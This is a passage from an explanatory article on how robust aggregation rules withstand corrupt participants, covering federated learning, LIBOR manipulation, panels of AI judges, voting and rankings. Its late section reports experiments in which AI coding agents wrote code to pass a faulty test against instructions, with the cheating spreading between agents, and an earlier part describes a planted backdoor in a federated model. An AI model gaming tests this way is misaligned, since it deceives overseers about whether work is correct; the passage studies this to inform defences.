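| Averaging | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | not valid | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| MultiKrum | not valid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

With no attack, Krum lost 13 points on breast cancer and 26 on skin lesions. Centered clipping lost almost nothing and did better than averaging on heart disease.

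The median and similar rules gave the least influence to participants with unusual updates, regardless of how much data they held. For heart disease, the median gave the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data, about half of an equal share of influence. For skin lesions, it also gave about half an equal share to the largest centre, which held 53% of the images.

When one participant attacked, the robust rules helped in the pools of six. Across attacks and attackers, plain averaging lost a mean of 8.8 points on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions, while the robust rules lost between 1.5 and 5.5. With four hospitals, the robust rules brought no clear benefit, ending between 64.1% and 65.0% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for plain averaging.

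Corruption that stayed within the spread of the honest workers again did more harm under the median than under averaging. In the heart disease pool, it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median and by 0.3 points under averaging.

Some of the apparent damage came from missing data rather than false reports. The study repeated each run without the attacker. When the largest skin centre attacked, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centered clipping lost 10.9 to 13.3 points, but 7.5 to 10.4 of those points came from losing the centre's honest data, which no aggregator can recover.

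When participants were weighted in proportion to their data, this centre held more than half of the total weight and alone determined the weighted median. As a result, the damage from its false reports rose from 3.8 to 25.1 points. These results come from simple, mostly linear models, so the sizes of the effects may differ for large neural networks.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* found similar limits with four aircraft operators training a model to predict engine failures. One corrupt operator planted a backdoor that hid signs of failure. Under averaging, the backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time without significantly changing the model's ordinary accuracy. Krum reduced that rate about tenfold. When two of the four operators colluded, the median and trimmed mean failed as completely as averaging, and only Krum still resisted the attack.

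Krum has no guarantee with only four participants, and two colluders can control it by sending identical vectors, so its success against this pair depended on what they happened to send. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* similarly notes that the median does not always fail in a round with too many corrupt participants, because the result also depends on the false values and on how the honest values are spread.

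## Do the thresholds hold for panels of human or AI advisors?

LIBOR, a former benchmark interest rate, was a trimmed mean of reports from a panel with corrupt members. Every London business day, each bank on the panel reported the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The calculation dropped roughly the highest and lowest quarters of these reports and averaged the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on LIBOR and similar rates, so the banks had a large stake in the rate they helped set.

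In 2012, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 6289-12*, the bank's submitters often agreed to its traders' requests for false submissions, and the traders also worked with traders at other banks to influence Euribor, the euro equivalent of LIBOR. In its order against Barclays, the CFTC (2012) dated the requests from at least mid-2005 to autumn 2007, with occasional ones into 2009. The CFTC later found that yen rate submitters at Lloyds TSB and Rabobank had also colluded.

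### How far a few banks could move LIBOR

A bank can move a trimmed mean even when the calculation discards its submission. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, give an example from the Australian dollar LIBOR of 29 June 2012, when seven banks submitted rates and the calculation dropped one at each end. Suppose the lowest bank had matched the highest bank's 4.03% instead. The calculation would have dropped the false submission at the top. But the second-lowest submission, 3.99%, would now have been the lowest and dropped out too, and the honest 4.03% would have entered the average in its place. The average of five submissions would have risen by 0.04/5 = 0.008 percentage points, or 0.8 basis points. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.)

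Eisl and colleagues repeated this calculation for about 1,900 days between 2005 and 2012, raising the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest. The table gives the average results in basis points.

| Rate | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | Gap between highest and lowest submission | Shift by one bank | Shift by three banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 11.6 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
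| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 12.4 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 15.9 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

These shifts are small, but Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that a change of one basis point could earn or cost it 68 million euros. The shifts grew when the banks disagreed more. Three banks could move the US dollar rate by 0.16 basis points on average before July 2007 and by 2.15 afterwards, during the financial crisis.

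With seven banks and one submission dropped at each end, two colluding banks were enough to break the rule. The estimates for the Australian rate stay small only because Eisl and colleagues capped the manipulators' submissions at that day's highest submission. They also treated the actual submissions as honest, although some were probably false.

Replacing the trimmed mean with the median would have reduced the shifts by about a third. Choosing one submission at random would not have reduced them on average and would have made the results more erratic. A larger panel also helps, as the table shows. But each LIBOR bank reported its own borrowing costs, so adding weaker banks would have changed what the rate measured.

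Eisl and colleagues considered it close to impossible to detect a particular manipulation from the submissions, because honest banks moved up and down the ranking so often from day to day. Investigators relied on emails and telephone calls to identify the culprits.

A trimmed mean cannot protect against a motive that most of the panel shares. In late 2008, according to the CFTC, the British bank HBOS lowered its submissions to look healthier than it was. Any bank under suspicion had the same reason to lower its own, and if most of the panel had done so, the median would have been too low as well. *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) explains that whole subsets of the panel could have formed a cartel, and that later reforms have not removed this possibility.

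### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some average the scores of several such judges. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces this average with the geometric median, which withstands any corrupt minority. The paper uses scores from 13 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. On one of these, HelpSteer 2, the models rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and human ratings serve as the truth.

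Most of the tests used panels of three judges. Acharya and colleagues replaced each judge's scores for an answer with false ones at a fixed rate of up to 50%. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical distance from the truth.

| False scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute | Mean and geometric median within about 0.3 of each other |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Mean and geometric median within about 0.3 of each other |
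| Lowest or highest score at random on each attribute | At 30% corruption on HelpSteer 2, about 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median |
| Extreme values far outside the scale | At 40% corruption on HelpSteer 2, about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median |
| None | Geometric median up to 6.4% worse than the mean, typically 0.9% |

The most dramatic result is the least useful, because a score in the thousands is recognisably invalid on a scale from 0 to 4 even without a robust aggregator. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is also worse than the error from ignoring the judges and answering 2 for every attribute. The error is this large because each of the three judges is corrupt 40% of the time, so at least two are corrupt in 35% of cases, which is beyond the breakdown point of any rule of this kind.

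The gain of about 19% against random extreme scores is more relevant, because those scores are all valid. In the same test, the panel of three small judges also had a lower error than a single model with 18 times as many parameters, whose error was 1.55. But false scores replaced 30% of the large model's ratings too, and there were no other judges' ratings to outweigh them.

In a control test, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the true scores plus random noise (standard deviation 0.8). The mean did slightly better than the geometric median, as theory predicts for unbiased errors. All the aggregators became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, so the artificial noise was evidently less harmful than the real judges' errors.

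Acharya and colleagues measured how often real judges failed by counting cases where the software could not extract valid scores from a judge's answer and recorded zeros instead. The average rate was 0.6% on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on the multilingual HelpSteer 3 and zero on UltraFeedback. The smallest model failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 answers. The software can detect these failures, so it could leave out the judge instead of recording a zero. Errors that look like ordinary scores are harder to handle. On UltraFeedback, three Claude models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points too low on average, and several small models were too generous by similar amounts. If most of a panel errs in the same direction, the geometric median of its scores will too.

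The experiments therefore support using a robust rule as a precaution with little downside, but they do not show how much it improves real evaluations. Acharya and colleagues call a large test with naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

### Scores with a fixed range

Acharya and colleagues also prove that the mean has unbounded bias if any judge has a chance of failing, however large the panel. The proof depends on scores outside the scale. If one of three judges fails 30% of the time, that judge's false scores must average 20 points above the truth to give the mean a bias of 2. If the scale ends at 4, the software can reject such scores.

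If every score must lie on a scale of length K, one corrupt judge among n can move the mean by at most K/n. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is 1.33 points with three judges and 0.31 with 13. If a share e of the judges is corrupt, together they can move the mean by at most eK. This limits the bias, but the limit doesn't shrink as the panel grows, so part of the argument for robust rules still holds.

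The usual breakdown point is then uninformative, as in the earlier percentages example, where the mean formally never broke down. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a breakdown function, which gives the smallest corrupt share that can cause a shift of at least a given size. The table applies this idea to the 11 forecasts from the first section, treated as percentages between 0 and 100.

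| Shift of at least | Corrupt advisors needed, mean | Corrupt advisors needed, median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 4 |
| 10 points | 2 | 5 |
| 20 points | 4 | 6 |
| 30 points | 7 | 6 |
| 40 points | 9 | 6 |

The median resists small and moderate shifts better, but six corrupt advisors can push it to 100, whereas the mean still depends on the five honest ones. A decision-maker who could tolerate an error of 20 points but not 40 might reasonably prefer the mean.

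The mean also does better on an evenly divided panel, where a single report can decide the median. With six reports of 0 and five of 100, changing one 0 to 100 moves the median by 100 points and the mean by about 9.

A fixed range also makes it more reasonable to ignore the advisors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a constant answer of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) shows that this can be the best available guarantee even when every expert is honest. Suppose two experts each see one of two coins, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each expert considers both outcomes equally likely, so their reports reveal nothing, although the two coins together determine the answer. If the decision-maker knows nothing about how the experts' information is related, no rule that uses only their medians or prediction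 intervals has a better worst case than always answering 1/2. A breakdown point does not account for this problem, since it counts corrupt advisors and both experts here are honest.

### Advice that is a choice

Many panels recommend an option, such as a supplier or a job candidate, instead of a number. Suppose 60 of 100 advisors are honest and split their votes evenly among three options they consider equally good, so each gets 20 votes. The other 40 all vote for a fourth, bad option, which wins despite the honest majority because the honest votes are split.

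If the honest advisors split evenly over m good options, a corrupt share e wins a plurality vote when e is greater than (1 − e)/m, or

e > 1/(m + 1)

The limit on the share of corrupt advisors is one half with one good option, a quarter with three, and about 9% with ten. Open questions with many acceptable answers are therefore the easiest to manipulate.

Asking advisors for more information restores the limit of one half in this example. If advisors may approve as many options as they like, each good option gets at least 60 approvals and the bad one gets 40. If advisors rank the options, each good option beats the bad one 60 to 40 in a direct comparison. The corrupt advisors can still influence which good option wins, but that does little harm.

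In any plurality vote, the winner's margin can show that corrupt advisors didn't change the outcome, even if we don't know what the honest advisors think. One corrupt advisor can change the difference between two options by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one to the other. So if the winner leads by more than 2f votes and at most f advisors are corrupt, the same option would have won had everyone been honest. For example, a 55 to 45 result is safe against four corrupt advisors but not five, who could have turned a 50 to 50 tie into that lead.

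### Rankings

The method of combining rankings can matter as much as the number of corrupt advisors. The Borda rule orders the options by their average rank. Suppose all the honest advisors rank four options A, X, C, D, and the corrupt ones put X first and A last. If e is the corrupt share, the average ranks are

A: (1 − e) + 4e

X: 2(1 − e) + e

X overtakes A when e exceeds one quarter, even though every honest advisor prefers A. With ten options, a little over 10% is enough, because the corrupt advisors can rank A tenth. The Copeland rule scores each option by how many others it beats in direct comparisons, so A still wins as long as honest advisors are a majority.

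That advantage depends on the honest advisors agreeing. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with the advisors' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Goibert and colleagues give an example with four options in which changing less than 5% of the rankings can reverse more than half of the pairs in the result. A small fraction of corrupt advisors can reverse the entire order when honest opinion is almost evenly divided among all possible rankings, but it takes a large fraction when nearly everyone agrees. If the honest advisors agree on everything except the order of two neighbouring options, a few corrupt advisors can decide that order but little else. Goibert and colleagues therefore allow ties between options that the panel barely distinguishes.

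*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower limit on the threshold for rules based on average scores, including Borda and Copeland. It represents each ranking as a vector of length at most M, so replacing one of N rankings can move the average by at most 2M/N. If the average can move a distance r before the order changes, the order is safe as long as the corrupt share is below r/(2M). A close contest has a small r, so the threshold again depends on the honest opinions as well as the rule.

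In simulations with 3,000 advisors and seven options, both rules withstood much more corruption than this limit guarantees. But the corrupt advisors all submitted the exact reverse of the true ranking, which is not always the most effective attack. In the example with A and X, reversing the honest ranking would put X third, and A would keep its lead until half of the advisors were corrupt. If the corrupt advisors put X first instead, A would lose its lead when only a quarter of the advisors were corrupt.

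### The probability of a corrupt majority

A breakdown point states how many corrupt advisors a rule can withstand, but not how likely it is that there will be more. Suppose each of 11 advisors has a 20% chance of being corrupt. The expected number is 2.2, well below the six needed to break the median. If the advisors become corrupt independently, the probability of six or more is

Σ C(11, j) · 0.2ʲ · 0.8¹¹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 6 to 11

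which is about 1.2%. C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the 11 advisors. For a trimmed mean that drops two reports from each end, the probability of failure is 38%, because three corrupt advisors are enough.

If each advisor has a 20% chance of being corrupt, a panel of 101 independent advisors has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a corrupt majority. But if the same cause corrupts all the advisors at once, such as a shared employer or a flaw in a model that they all use, the chance is 20%, however large the panel is.

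Real panels lie between these extremes. Acharya and colleagues found average correlations between the judges' scores of 0.49 on the two HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. They use a standard formula in which N advisors whose errors have a correlation of γ are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent ones. With γ = 0.49, three judges are worth about 1.5, 13 are worth 1.9, and no number is worth more than about two.

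These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the formula requires the correlation between judges' errors, not their scores. Two perfect judges would have perfectly correlated scores because both would be right. Acharya and colleagues also measured whether two judges tend to be near the reference scores on the same answers, which is closer to what the formula requires. That correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53.

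A correlation of about 0.5 between advisors' failures makes a corrupt majority much more likely in the panel of 11. Suppose the advisors all fail or succeed together on half of the questions and fail independently on the other half. The probability of a corrupt majority is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1.2%, or about 11%. If the chance of failure instead varies smoothly from question to question, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives about 17%. Choosing advisors who fail for different reasons can therefore matter more than adding advisors or switching to a rule with a slightly higher breakdown point.

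### Corruption that spreads

In the calculation so far, advisors are corrupted before they report. AI agents that see each other's work can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to write code just to pass it. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

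In one experiment, 94% of the agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. In separate tests with nothing in the shared record, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. A decision-maker who tested the agents before they had seen any cheating would have expected about 1% to be corrupt, and might have chosen a rule that withstands 10% or 20%. A 30% share would have exceeded the limits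 of even a 25% trimmed mean and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator (about 29%).

Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat in 84 trials. These results come from programming tasks in which cheating was the only way to pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. The 30% figure is therefore not a general estimate for AI panels. The experiments still give a reason to collect every report before the advisors see each other's answers, and to combine models from different developers.

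### When not everyone responds

The corrupt share among the advisors who respond can differ from the share among those invited. An earlier section showed how this can happen by chance when a server picks ten of 100 phones. Corrupt advisors can also make it happen by responding more reliably than honest ones. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* gives a formula for the approximate corrupt share among those who respond:

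f·p_B / (f·p_B + (N − f)·p_H)

Here f of the N advisors are corrupt, a corrupt advisor responds with probability p_B, and an honest one responds with probability p_H. If 20 of 100 advisors are corrupt and always respond, while the honest ones respond half the time, a third of the responses are corrupt. That share rises to half if the honest advisors respond only a quarter of the time.

If a new panel makes each decision, the risk of at least one corrupt majority grows with the number of decisions. When each panel independently has a probability P of a corrupt majority, the probability of at least one in W decisions is 1 − (1 − P)ᵂ. With P = 1.2%, as for the 11 independent advisors, this is about 69% over 100 decisions. A permanent panel whose members do not change sides has a 1.2% chance of having a corrupt majority every time and a 98.8% chance of never having one. Changing the members therefore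 makes an occasional corrupt majority likely but a long run of them very unlikely.

The same paper recommends waiting to decide until enough participants have responded. For the median, 2f + 1 responses are enough. If at most 20 of the 100 advisors are corrupt, any 41 responses include at least 21 honest ones. Krum would need 43 responses. The corrupt advisors cannot prevent a decision by staying silent, because the 80 honest ones can supply enough responses. However, the panel may have to wait a long time if honest advisors rarely respond.
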